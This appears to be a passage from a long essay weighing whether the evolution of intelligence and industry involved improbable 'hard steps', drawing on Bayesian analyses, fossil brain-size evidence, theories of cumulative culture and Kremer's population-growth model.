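Carter assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) and used the dates to estimate how hard each was, as measured by the average wait for it.

Their method is Bayesian, so they began with a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible average wait seemed before they looked at the dates. To avoid presupposing even the order of magnitude, they gave every factor of ten the same weight, from about five minutes, the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10^19 years. They then calculated how well each combination of average waits predicts the actual dates, and corrected for the selection effect by dividing by the chance that all the steps would happen before Earth became uninhabitable.

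After the correction, the dates are evidence against short average waits. A step that took a billion years is very unlikely to have an average wait of a million, because it would normally have happened much sooner. But the dates can't distinguish long waits from extremely long ones, because both predict the dates equally well. The table shows how the dates changed the weight given to different chances of completing all four transitions within Earth's lifetime.

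| Chance of completing all four transitions | Weight before considering the dates | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare if it requires similar transitions elsewhere. The dates are evidence against quick, easy transitions, but the estimate of how rare intelligence is comes largely from the prior, which assigns the same probability to an average wait of 10^18 to 10^19 years as to one of 1 to 10 billion years. Someone who doubts that the longer waits are plausible can accept the dates and still reject the most extreme figures.

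They tested how much the prior would have to change to put half its weight on at least a 10% chance of completing four transitions. It would have to exclude every average wait above about four billion years. They think a limit that low is unrealistic, because nobody knows enough about these transitions to rule out longer waits.

Several discoveries could also overturn the result:

- *A second origin.* If one of the transitions happened twice independently, it can't be astronomically unlikely. Multicellular life, for example, evolved more than 40 times.
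- *A much earlier date.* Evidence of life within five million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough to show that its origin was not extremely rare. Complex cells three billion years ago would not be enough, since an average wait of more than a trillion years would still fit.
- *A much longer future.* If Earth were going to stay habitable far longer than climate models suggest, hard steps would not explain why they all happened so soon.
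- *Another explanation for the delays.* A model without rare chance events would have to account for the late arrival of complex cells as well as of intelligence.

Adopting the self-indication assumption would also reverse the conclusion, without any new fossils.

The chance of completing *n* hard steps rises as *T*ⁿ, where *T* is the time available. Red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, can last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. If their planets were as habitable as Earth, each would be 40,000 times as likely as Earth to complete two hard steps and 1.6 billion times as likely to complete four, so humans should expect to find themselves orbiting a red dwarf. Because we orbit the Sun instead, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that some other factor, such as stellar flares, makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex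 life. If astronomers find that these planets are hospitable, the case for several hard steps will be much weaker.

### Could the environment have caused the delays?

Mills and colleagues offer the most developed alternative explanation. They consider five popular candidates for hard steps: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They argue that all five may have been likely, but each had to wait until conditions on Earth allowed it. Oxygen provides their clearest evidence for the last three steps.

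| Step | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When Earth reached that level | Delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4% | 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago | 0.3 to 0.8 billion years |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% | Disputed | From almost none to more than half a billion years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 53 to 59% | About 0.4 billion years ago | 0.4 billion years |

Oxygen can't explain the first two steps, which happened before the atmosphere contained any appreciable amount of it. Mills and colleagues suggest that photosynthesis may not have been possible until the oceans cooled. Some evidence puts early seas above 70 °C, close to the upper limit for oxygen-producing bacteria, but many climate models put them between 0 and 40 °C.

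Even where the evidence for it is good, a lack of oxygen explains only part of the delay. A slow increase in brain size could account for the last 400 million years before humans, but it is less obvious what gradual process would account for the hundreds of millions of years between the arrival of enough oxygen and the first complex cells.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a gate in one version of their model, in which vertebrates could not reach land until oxygen had risen, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates were on land. Both transitions then looked quick, and fast rates became much more plausible. Even so, more than 60% of the probability stayed on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in 10^12. A gate therefore doesn't exclude hard steps, but it isn't evidence for them either, since the very slow rates remain probable mainly because the prior allowed them.

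### Why a single origin may not mean bad odds

The usual sign of a hard step is that it happened only once. Eyes evolved about 40 times, so they don't look like a hard step, but all complex cells descend from one ancestor. If an unsuitable environment had been the only obstacle, several lineages should have been ready to take the step when the environment became suitable. Mills and colleagues accept this, and give several reasons why only one of those lineages might be visible today.

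One reason an innovation can look unique is that the other examples died out. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations are mostly very old, which is what we would expect if extinction had erased the others. The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how this could happen. The ancestors of algae and plants began to photosynthesize over a billion years ago by taking in bacteria that already could. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but *Paulinella* did the same with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived a billion years ago and then died out, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognized it as a second case.

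The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from following. Bacteria evolved two basic ways of getting energy from light, one based on chlorophyll and the other on a molecule called retinal. According to models, each works best where the other is weak, so together they leave no room for a newcomer. Similarly, Mills and colleagues raise the possibility that several hominin species were approaching human intelligence until *Homo sapiens* took over the niche and drove them to extinction.

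In other cases, success destroys the conditions that made it possible. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, would prevent life from starting again in the same way, although it doesn't harm most existing life.

These mechanisms mean that a single known origin is weak evidence of a hard step, especially if the step is very old. They don't show that any of the five steps was easy. The extinction argument is particularly hard to test because, if it is right, most of the evidence has disappeared. This kind of argument is harder for either side to make about a recent step in animals with good fossils.

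### The case for hard steps after all

Carter had already considered oxygen. He agrees that large animals needed it, but thinks life caused its late rise. In his account, sexual reproduction sped up evolution and produced many new kinds of organism, whose buried remains took carbon out of circulation and left more oxygen in the air. If sex was a hard step, oxygen rose late because of that step, so oxygen is not a separate explanation for the delay.

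Mills and colleagues reply that, once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time. Some models reproduce Earth's pattern of rising oxygen from the ordinary cycling of chemicals through rocks, air and sea. But they concede that if the rise was itself unlikely, a version of the hard-steps model would still hold, with the improbable events being geological rather than biological.

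In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that every major step in Earth's history might have waited for the right conditions. The strongest reply is that the steps are roughly evenly spaced, and the typical interval is about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict both facts, but without them Hanson thinks the match between the interval and the time left must be "a remarkable coincidence".

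The even spacing is weaker evidence for hard steps than it seems. Mills and colleagues calculate that their five candidates are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and that the longest interval is only two to three times the shortest. Hard steps should usually be much less regular. If four intervals come from random hard steps, there is only a 10% chance that the longest is no more than three times the shortest, and about a 3% chance that it is no more than twice the shortest. Earth's record may look so regular partly because some researchers use even spacing as a criterion for choosing candidates.

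The match with the time remaining is better evidence because nobody chose that number to fit, but it is only one number. If we had considered every value from zero to five billion years equally likely before seeing any climate model, the chance of landing within a factor of two of 0.84 billion years would have been about 25%. The match therefore favours hard steps only a little. A gate could also make it less surprising, because Earth's interior cools and the Sun brightens over billions of years.

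The explanations can also be combined. Hanson notes that if gates and slow climbs used up part of Earth's window, Carter's formulas apply to what is left. If oxygen held back intelligence until 400 million years ago and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the window for any later hard step is 1.4 billion years long. Humans appeared 29% of the way through it. With one hard step, the chance of finishing that early is 29%, but with five it is about 0.2%. A late gate is therefore compatible with one or perhaps two hard steps since then, but hardly with a long series.

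Mills and colleagues propose using telescopes to decide between a late-opening environment and a hard step. If life advanced when the environment became suitable, oxygen should be common in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets that are old enough. If photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step, oxygen should be rare. Such a survey would test the early steps but provide little evidence about brains. The best evidence about brains is on Earth, in how often large ones evolved and how close other animals have come to human intelligence.

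| | Slow climb | Hard step | Hard step with a closing window | Environmental gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of major steps | Depends on how far there is to go and how fast lineages change; similar on similar planets | Random, but even on average and comparable to the time remaining | As short as the opportunity, however hard the step | Each step follows the opening of its gate; no necessary link to the time remaining |
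| Repeated origins | Likely, at different dates | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Likely, in several lineages at about the same time, unless the first shuts out the rest |
| Progress of other lineages | Close behind and still advancing | Stopped short of the step, even after a very long time | Stopped short of the step, with the opportunity now gone | Many advance together once the gate opens |

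## Was the last stretch to human-level intelligence a hard step?

In a mailing-list discussion of the Great Filter in 1996, Eric Watt Forste suggested that the filter might lie in the step to advanced tool use. Someone objected that our ancestors took that step soon after humanlike primates appeared, and Hanson thought this a strong objection. When a hard step succeeds, it usually takes a large share of the available time, so a step that took a few million years out of billions was probably not hard.

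Hanson therefore considered an earlier step: the feature that allows mammals to have big brains, combined with an event that removed the dinosaurs. Birds are a problem for this idea, because they descend from dinosaurs and have brains as big as mammals' (presumably he meant relative to body size). By his dates, the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived 310 million years ago, soon after animals began to lay eggs on land. Either the last hard step was the egg that could be laid on land, or mammal brains have some special organization that bird brains lack.

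Forste preferred to draw the line between brains with language and brains without it. Hanson replied that a very hard step such as language was unlikely to have come so soon after the large brains that made it possible, unless it needed some very unusual environment. He couldn't see what that environment would be. He thought a hard step could still lie far back, in something basic about mammal brains that "just needed time to flower into us". To test this, he suggested asking whether anything about birds' brains would have stopped them from becoming like us if they had had hands and a richer social life.

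In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that brain size is not a filter. He quotes the study of 511 mammal species, in which researchers compared each species' relative brain size with when it appeared. The groups whose relative brain size rose over time tended to be those whose living members are social. Hanson concludes that big brains are likely given enough time and sociality, and that sociality is likely too.

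The study doesn't support that much. One reader of the post noted that carnivores and insectivores showed no trend, although the sample included 129 carnivores and only 20 primates. Another pointed out that large brains may make animals social instead of the reverse. The first point doesn't refute Hanson's argument, which needs brain size to keep rising in only one lineage. But the reader who raised it added that, without primates, the largest-brained groups would be whales and dolphins, followed by the order that includes horses and rhinoceroses. Neither group has hands, so even if brain size rises steadily in some mammal lineage, those animals may not be able to build things.

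### What an early arrival is worth as evidence

The essay in Inference draws the opposite conclusion from the timing. It argues that human-like intelligence took so long to appear that it is probably difficult to evolve and uncommon. The disagreement is largely about which starting point to measure that time from.

| Clock starts with | Time until humans | Total time available | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
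| A habitable Earth | 4.3 billion years | 6 billion years | 72% |
| The first animals | 580 million years | 1.78 billion years | 33% |
| The first social, tool-using animals | At most 100 million years | 1.3 billion years | At most 8% |

Although humans came late in the history of life, they came early in the history of clever animals. The bottom row is the relevant one for the last stretch to human-level intelligence, because the slow evolution of complex cells or a lack of oxygen could have caused the earlier delays.

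A simple calculation shows how much this early arrival should count. Humans and dolphins last shared an ancestor about 100 million years ago. Suppose that animals have another billion years, which makes 1,100 million in total, and compare two hypotheses:

- *Easy.* Human-level intelligence reliably appears after *N* million years of steady progress, and every value of *N* is equally likely.
- *Hard.* The same progress is necessary, but afterwards the lineage also has to wait for a very unlikely event, which has the same tiny chance of happening in every year that remains.

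Since humans already exist, *N* can't be more than 100. If intelligence is easy, the chance that it appears in the hundredth million years is therefore 1/100. If it is hard, then on the planets where it appears at all, it is equally likely to do so at any time between *N* and 1,100. Averaging over the possible values of *N*, the chance that it appears in the hundredth million years is

(1/100) × (1/1,099 + 1/1,098 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.00095

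Dividing 0.01 by 0.00095 gives odds of about 10.5 to 1 in favour of the easy hypothesis. The hard hypothesis spreads its probability over about ten times as many years, so it assigns about a tenth as much to the date we observe.

The result depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Odds in favour of "easy" |
|---|---|
| As above | 10.5 to 1 |
| The clock starts 20 million years ago, when primates may have been about as clever as dolphins | 50 to 1 |
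| There is a 20% chance that the opportunity would have lasted only 200 million years | 4.6 to 1 |
| The opportunity would certainly have lasted only 200 million years | 1.4 to 1 |
| The steady progress could have taken up to 1,100 million years, and planets where it took less time produce more observers | 5.5 to 1 |

The last row corrects for a selection effect that the basic calculation leaves out. Planets where the steady progress is quick have more time left for the unlikely event, so they are more likely to produce observers. This makes an early date less surprising under the hard-step hypothesis.

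A short opportunity would weaken the argument most, because we could then infer little from a quick success about how hard the step was. That opportunity would be the unusual environment that Hanson couldn't identify, and nobody has shown that human evolution depended on one.

Odds of 10 to 1 also leave room for disagreement. Someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now put about 91% on "easy", while someone who thought "hard" a thousand times as likely as "easy" should still think it about 95 times as likely.

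### Clever species that stop

Both hypotheses assume that a lineage as clever as a dolphin will keep getting smarter. But most such lineages might stop before reaching human-level intelligence, even if their neurons were a tenth of the size and used a tenth of the energy.

The last stretch may have been a hard step for many reasons. A solitary animal has little use for communication, and an animal without hands can't do much with an idea for a tool. Language may be of little value even to social animals, since no other species seems to have a rudimentary version of it. A clever animal might also get so good at exploiting other species that further intelligence would add nothing. The speed of human evolution doesn't rule out a hard step, because anyone who asks the question will belong to a species that happened to have dexterous fingers, a social life and a suitable voice.

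But if most clever lineages fail, it is surprising that one of the first few succeeded. Suppose that humans came from the third lineage to become fairly clever, after dolphins and one other, and that 30 such lineages would appear over Earth's whole history. If success is extremely rare, then on a planet where it happens once, any of the 30 is equally likely to be the one. The chance that it is the third is 1 in 30, or about 3%. If a third of clever lineages succeed, the chance that the first success comes on the third try is

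2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 15%

which makes the observation more than four times as likely.

The exact definition of "fairly clever" matters less than it seems to, because a looser one would raise both the number of lineages so far and the number still to come. Including seals, tigers, some dogs and some of the large animals of the last ice age might give 30 lineages so far instead of three. If humans were the thirtieth of 300, that position would still be about 3.7 times as likely under the best case for easy success (one lineage in 30 succeeds) as under extreme rarity.

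The number of clever lineages that would eventually have appeared matters much more. If there would only ever have been six, and success was extremely rare, the chance that the third was the one to succeed is one in six, or 17%. That is slightly higher than the 15% above, so the evidence for easy success disappears.

People usually assume that clever lineages will keep appearing at a constant or rising rate for as long as animals survive. The fossils below show that the rate has risen so far. This trend is much less certain to continue for another billion years, because the brightening Sun will eventually reduce plant growth, and large-brained animals need a reliable supply of food. Future lineages might also keep evolving from the same few groups and stalling for the same reasons.

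The lineage count and the earlier calculation both rely on the fact that humans appeared early in the period when clever animals can exist. The lineage count measures that period in species instead of years, so multiplying the two sets of odds together would count the same evidence twice.

### How often intelligence has evolved

If getting from a simple brain to a clever one were a hard step, it should have happened only once. Biologists compare brains across body sizes with the *encephalization quotient* (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. An EQ of 1 is average for the group used as a standard, such as mammals. Biologists can use skulls and living relatives to trace how EQ changed in several lineages.

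| Lineage | Last ancestor shared with humans | When its intelligence seems to have arisen | Tools and social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| New World monkeys | More than 36 million years ago | Within the last 27 million years | Capuchins use stone tools and learn from one another |
| Dolphins | About 100 million years ago | After rises in EQ about 35 and 20 to 15 million years ago | Complex societies with local traditions, some involving tools |
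| Elephants | More than 66 million years ago | Within the last 30 million years | Break off branches to swat flies; complex societies |
| Parrots | About 310 million years ago | 40 to 30 million years ago | Some cockatoos make sets of tools and use them in sequence |
| Crows | About 310 million years ago | Within roughly the last 15 million years | New Caledonian crows make probes from twigs and leaves |
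| Octopuses | Nearly 600 million years ago | Probably within the last 100 million years | One species carries its shelter with it; many live alone |

The ancestor that whales and dolphins shared with hippos had an EQ of less than 0.5, while dolphins now have one of 4 to 5. The elephant's early relative *Moeritherium*, which lived about 35 million years ago, had an EQ of about 0.2, roughly a tenth of a living elephant's. Monkeys in the Americas and those in Africa and Asia both started with an EQ of about 1 and separately evolved species with EQs above 3.

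Apes and Old World monkeys also seem to have become clever separately, which brings the total to at least eight origins in the last 100 million years. All but one of these lie outside our own line, so the selection effect doesn't explain them. They are good evidence that going from an ordinary animal brain to a clever one is not a hard step on Earth.

The eight lineages aren't independent trials, though. Three are primates, which inherited grasping hands and good eyesight from the same ancestors. All the mammals inherited the same basic type of brain, and all seven vertebrate lineages descend from an animal that already had a brain. If that animal's ancestors had passed some very improbable step, all its descendants would have benefited, and we couldn't infer from their repeated successes how improbable that step was.

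Octopuses are useful evidence because their last common ancestor with vertebrates probably had no brain. An octopus's brain consists of many lobes around the gullet and is very different from a mammal's, yet octopuses solve puzzles, find their way from memory and carry objects for later use. If their intelligence evolved independently of ours, the difficult part can't have been something unique to vertebrates.

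*The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an essay on the Great Filter, uses this kind of reasoning to guess that the filter lies before the first central nervous system. The evidence is consistent with that guess, but octopuses and dolphins evolved on the same planet. Earth may have been unusually stable, or unusually good for large animals in some other way. Intelligence could then evolve repeatedly here and almost never on other planets with simple animals.

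Octopus intelligence appears to be recent, although the octopus line is very old. The earliest cephalopods had hard shells and probably had simple brains like that of the nautilus, a living relative that kept its shell. Complex octopus brains seem to have evolved only after their ancestors lost their shells and later moved into shallow water and onto the sea floor, where they faced more predators and more varied surroundings. The fossils and the brains of living relatives therefore don't support the suggestion that octopuses have been clever for half a billion years without becoming more intelligent.

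### Why so recent?

Animals existed for about 500 million years before any of these lineages became clever. Troodontids, the dinosaurs with the largest brains for their bodies, had about the same relative brain size as an ostrich or a chicken. Among the extinct relatives of mammals, the best candidate for an early clever animal is *Kawingasaurus*, a burrower that lived about 255 million years ago. Its EQ was 0.52, three times that of its relatives but well below the average for living mammals. Even after the dinosaurs died out, mammals' bodies grew larger for about ten million years before their brains began to catch up.

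Eight origins so close together look like the result of an environmental gate, which would let several lineages advance at about the same time. Flowering plants are a better candidate for that gate than the cooling of the climate around 23 million years ago. They made the land much more productive from late in the age of the dinosaurs onwards, which would have helped mammals and birds to feed brains that use a lot of energy, though it is harder to see how they would have helped octopuses. Cooling is a candidate because large brains produce heat that an animal has to lose. But parrots probably became clever before the climate cooled, in the tropics, and primates and elephants evolved large brains in warm climates.

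Human-level intelligence could also have evolved without a hard step. Even if brains are equally likely to grow or shrink in any lineage, the largest will tend to get larger over time, because brain size has a minimum of zero and no fixed maximum. More species means more chances for an unusually large brain. The number of species has grown greatly over the past 540 million years, and if that growth was exponential, very clever animals should be rare for a long time and then appear in quick succession.

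In 1983, the palaeontologist Dale Russell fitted a curve to the highest EQ in each period. His equation implies that the maximum doubled about every 51 million years for half a billion years. Such a steady rise would fit a slow climb well, but several of the early points are EQs of living animals, such as the lamprey and the coelacanth, which Russell used as stand-ins for extinct ones. Researchers also disagree about whether the number of species grew exponentially or levelled off.

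Neither explanation depends on a lucky event just before humans evolved. If there was a gate, animals might not have had enough energy to support large brains until plants provided more food. If brain sizes spread randomly, the energy large brains need could have kept most lineages from evolving them, while a few drifted into ways of life where the extra neurons were worth the energy they used.

### Large brains without technology

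Dolphins are the best test of whether a large brain is enough to produce technology that improves from one generation to the next. Their relative brain size rose sharply 20 to 15 million years ago, which gives some independent support to Hanson's informal date for the first human-sized dolphin brains. In some members of the dolphin group, relative brain size has grown faster over the last ten million years than it did in hominins. Dolphins are also social, live long and learn from one another, but none has developed such a technology.

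The disputed neuron counts determine how strongly this counts against an explanation based on computation alone. If pilot whales have 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice the human number, then a great deal of computation has not produced anything like human technology. If the figure is closer to 3 billion, dolphins have human-sized brains but much less computation in the cortex than humans, and the comparison is far weaker evidence.

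Living in water may be the simplest reason dolphins lack technology. A dolphin can't make fire or grip a tool firmly, and it may swim far without finding a stone, whereas a land animal usually has something to pick up. But hands can't be the whole answer, since octopuses have eight flexible arms and New Caledonian crows make hooked tools with their beaks.

Elephants are the more puzzling case. They have long lives, close social groups, a trunk that can handle unfamiliar tools and bodies that could easily feed more neurons. Their cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours, which fits an explanation based on computation but doesn't explain why selection never added more. The benefit of additional neurons must have been too small, most likely because elephants lack a way to build on what earlier generations learned.

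### Why only one lineage built up a culture

Many animals learn from one another, but only humans have cumulative culture without any obvious limit. New Caledonian crows come closest among birds. Their tools differ from place to place in ways that suggest the crows gradually improved an older design, though the improvements seem to have stopped after a few stages. If cumulative culture turned a clever ape into an industrial species, the last stretch was hard only if cumulative culture was hard to acquire.

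The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks evolution wasn't selecting for human-level intelligence. In a passage that Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's survival has little to do with making technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge. A few simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at all of these, but evolution doesn't select for changes just because they would help distant descendants. In his view, culture is very valuable to a group, but an individual gains very little by passing on what it knows. Once human ancestors began to benefit from culture, selection changed direction and ability rose quickly.

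Christiano and Ngo were debating whether AI might improve just as suddenly, but the biological question stands on its own. Ngo accepts that apes have fairly good general and social skills and seriously lack cultural ones, such as language, imitation and teaching. He offers three explanations for this and gives very rough estimates of how likely each is to be the main one:

- Cultural skills are not very useful until an animal's other abilities are close to human level (40%).
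- They would be useful earlier, but selection doesn't directly favour them (45%).
- They are too complex to evolve until other abilities are in place (15%).

The case for a usefulness threshold comes partly from simulations by Lewis and Laland, in which the value of culture rises exponentially with the accuracy of copying. If each generation has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill will last for 10 attempts on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts for 20, and at 99% for 100. A small, smooth improvement in memory or attention can therefore give people much longer to improve the skill. A reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so an animal that gets better at copying would acquire skills gradually. Ngo replied that accuracy probably matters more in cumulative culture, where some skills depend on others.

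Christiano's explanation is strongest for language. The first animal with a new language ability would have nobody to talk to. Listeners also need some protection against lies, and honest speakers need some return for sharing what they know. These problems reduce the benefit to an individual, but Ngo notes that many kinds of helpful behaviour overcame them, perhaps by starting among relatives. Since chimpanzees help one another, he finds it odd that a more useful form of sharing never evolved among them. Ngo still gives this explanation the most weight, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

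Animal behavior fits parts of both accounts. Copying is widespread, and in two areas of the monkey cortex about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Evolution has evidently produced some forms of social learning. Deliberate teaching is much rarer, which Christiano's account predicts, because teaching takes up the teacher's time while copying benefits the animal that does it. The threshold account better explains why animals that already copy one another accumulate so little knowledge.

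One commenter on Ngo's post thinks the argument depends on whether a monkey with a little more culture would have more offspring. Nobody has measured this. The answer may differ between species, since a monkey that cracks nuts has more to learn from its mother than one that eats leaves.

The evidence suggests that at least the first stages were not very improbable. Monkeys that pound stones produce sharp flakes by accident, and some are almost indistinguishable from the cutting tools that hominins made more than 2.5 million years ago. Using such flakes would have been a small change to an existing habit. Brains later grew in parallel among ancient humans on different continents. Neanderthals, who separated from our ancestors more than 430,000 years ago, ended up with brains as large as ours, controlled fire and made tools from several parts. Some evidence suggests that they also had cumulative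 culture. However, they may have inherited the crucial abilities from the ancestor they shared with us, in which case they did not evolve them independently.

A hard step could still have occurred in that ancestor. Another commenter on Ngo's post argued that simple changes must have been enough, since humans did evolve, but allowed that a single freak mutation might have changed 50 things at once, all of them necessary for culture. Such an event would be extremely unlikely, yet observers would always find it in their own past. Fossils can't rule it out, because skulls and stone tools reveal very little about language. The short time between clever apes and humans is evidence against it, by roughly the odds calculated above.

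Ngo's explanations differ greatly in how much the energy used by computation matters. If culture becomes useful only once memory, attention and social understanding are good enough, the energy needed for those abilities could have delayed it for tens of millions of years without any hard step. If selection didn't favour sharing knowledge, extra neurons would not have brought elephants or dolphins much closer to technology, even if the neurons used very little energy. And if cultural skills were too complex to evolve until other abilities were in place, the delay comes partly from the energy those abilities use and partly from the time evolution took to find the cultural skills.

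## From human-sized brains to the industrial revolution

The proposal's clearest prediction about timing is that a species should industrialize soon after it becomes intelligent enough to do so. Suppose that a species needs some minimum of intelligence to build a technological civilization. If the computation gradient is steep, brains approach that minimum slowly, while culture can go from stone tools to steam engines very quickly by evolutionary standards. The first species to reach the minimum should then industrialize before its brain has improved much further, while it is still barely capable of industry.

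In *Superintelligence*, as quoted on Goodreads, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we filled this niche because we got there first, not because we were especially well suited to it.

Rough numbers make this plausible. Hominin brains about tripled in three million years, a pace of about 12% per 300,000 years. If the computation needed rises with the square of ability, 12% more computation adds about 6% more ability, and if it rises with the cube, less than 4%. A species that took 300,000 years to industrialize would therefore be close to the minimum ability for industry. But it would also be fairly close if the gradient were gentle and 12% more computation added 12% more ability. So even if we are barely capable of industry, that is hardly evidence that computation is expensive.

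The blogger bternarytau (2018) argues from the speed of brain evolution. It took about 50 million years and major structural changes to get from the brains of rat-like animals to those of chimpanzees, but only about five million years and minor changes to get from there to human brains. Such a fast process was unlikely to end just as civilization began, so we are probably at our present level of intelligence because it was enough to start building a civilization.

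Fossils are awkward for this argument. Human brains had reached roughly their present size by 300,000 years ago and haven't grown since, so civilization didn't interrupt a climb that was still under way. Brains more likely stopped growing when the next neuron no longer added more to fitness than it cost. That point could be just above the minimum for industry or a long way above it. (Skulls did become rounder until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the brain's organization may have kept changing after its size had settled.)

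The minimum intelligence needed for an industrial revolution also depends on circumstances. A species with a larger population, better crops or coal nearer the surface might industrialize with less. Bostrom's claim must therefore mean that we are close to the least intelligent species that could have industrialized on this planet. Nobody can measure how close, because there is only one industrial species to study.

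### A wait of 300,000 years

The LessWrong essay *How minimal is our intelligence?* discusses a remark by Branwen that resembles Bostrom's, and argues that the date of civilization depended more on food than on intelligence. A city needs food that keeps through several bad years, which in practice means grain and somewhere to store it. People were digging crude storage pits by 9500 BC, and by 6000 BC they had buildings that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years. The Fertile Crescent in the Middle East had an unusual variety of grains and a long dry season that suited them. Farming took off there once the climate stabilized after the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago.

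A similar warm period began about 130,000 years ago, but nobody built cities then. The essay attributes this to diet. Growing brains need a fatty acid called DHA, which early humans got mainly from fish in African lakes and rivers. About 80,000 years ago, a genetic change let people make DHA from other foods, which allowed them to live in drier places such as the Fertile Crescent. This can't be the whole explanation, because fossils from the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel show that *Homo sapiens* was living at the edge of the Fertile Crescent between 120,000 and 90,000 years ago. It seems more likely that the population was too small and had accumulated too little knowledge.

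One reader of the essay objected that the Sumerians may look like the founders of civilization only because conquerors destroy their rivals' records. The author replied that a large city's physical remains are much harder to erase than its records. Another reader claimed that industry could have come centuries earlier if the Library of Alexandria had survived, because later work on the kind of mathematics lost there led to calculus and then to physics. A third reader pointed out that this is a long chain of causes. But if the claim is right, the date of industrialization depended on something other than brains.

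*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, an economics paper, dates anatomically modern humans to 200,000 years ago and describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of the time since. Some researchers hold the controversial view that fully modern brains are only 40,000 years old, but even then people made very limited progress for tens of thousands of years. Farming, draft animals, metals, writing and cities all date from the last 10,000 years.

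Whether 300,000 years counts as "soon" depends on the scale. It is less than a hundredth of a per cent of Earth's history, so the prediction succeeds on that scale. But it is also more than 10,000 generations, during which the computation in each head stayed about the same. Because individual computation barely changed, it can't explain why people built factories in the eighteenth century AD rather than 50,000 years earlier or later, though it may explain why chimpanzees have none.

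### Climate and the start of farming

Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last ice age. The air held about a third less carbon dioxide than in the millennia before industry, which slowed plant growth, and much of the world was drier. The climate also changed sharply within decades or centuries, so a group that depended on a few local crops might have starved when it changed. About 11,600 years ago, the climate became warm and unusually steady. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger think farming then became almost compulsory, because farmers could feed more people from the same land and would eventually outnumber any neighbours who only hunted and gathered.

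People then began farming independently in the Fertile Crescent, China, New Guinea, West Africa and several parts of the Americas, all within about 7,000 years. People had lived in the first four regions for at least about 50,000 years. If farming had been equally likely to begin at any time in that period, the chance of it beginning in all four within the last 12,000 years would be 0.24⁴, or about 0.3%. A common cause is much more believable, and a change of climate could affect all the regions at once. A better brain could be the common cause only if it had evolved before these populations separated, which would leave most of the delay before farming unexplained.

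People also seem to have had the necessary skills before the climate settled. A group camping beside the Sea of Galilee 23,000 years ago was already gathering and grinding wild cereals.

Farming needed a suitable climate, but the warm period 130,000 years ago shows that a suitable climate was not enough. Climate also explains only the wait for the first farms, which took up about 96% of the 300,000 years. More than 11,000 years then passed between the first farms and the first factories.

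In *Can we solve the industrial revolution?*, Levine considers the origin of farming a solved question, as important as the origin of industry, and asks whether we can learn anything about industry from the solution. This is difficult because researchers can compare several independent origins of farming, but industry has only one.

### More people, more ideas

Farming allowed populations to grow, and the economist Michael Kremer thinks population largely determined the pace of invention. His *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines the old claims that more people have more ideas and that better technology feeds more people.

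In his simplest model, total output is

*Y* = *A* × *p*^*α* × *T*^(1−*α*)

where *A* is the level of technology, *p* the population and *T* the amount of land, which is fixed and can be set to 1. The exponent *α* is labour's share of output, perhaps two-thirds. Income per person is therefore *A* × *p*^(*α*−1), which falls as the land gets more crowded. When people have more than they need to maintain their numbers, the population grows until income is back at the old level. Technology therefore limits population, and at *α* = 2/3 a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

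Kremer then assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention can be used by everyone at no extra cost, so technology grows at the rate *g* × *p*, where *g* is inventiveness per person. Putting the two halves together, population grows at the rate

*k* × *p*, where *k* = *g* / (1 − *α*)

Ordinary exponential growth has a constant rate, but here the rate rises with the population. Starting from *p*₀ people, the population after *t* years is

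*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*p*₀ − *k* × *t*)

Suppose there are five million people and the first doubling takes 5,000 years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Years from the start | Population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 million |
| 5,000 | 10 million |
| 7,500 | 20 million |
| 8,750 | 40 million |
| 9,375 | 80 million |
| 9,844 | 320 million |
| 10,000 | Infinite |

For most of the run almost nothing seems to happen, and then growth explodes, although nobody has become any cleverer. The date is sensitive to small differences at the start, and beginning with 10% fewer people delays the explosion by about 1,100 years. Making everyone twice as inventive would halve the time it takes, so individual intelligence matters in the model as one influence on *g*. But brain size wasn't growing during this period, so it can't have raised *g*. *Population, technological progress and the evolution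 of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) extends the model by letting people's ability to innovate evolve as well.

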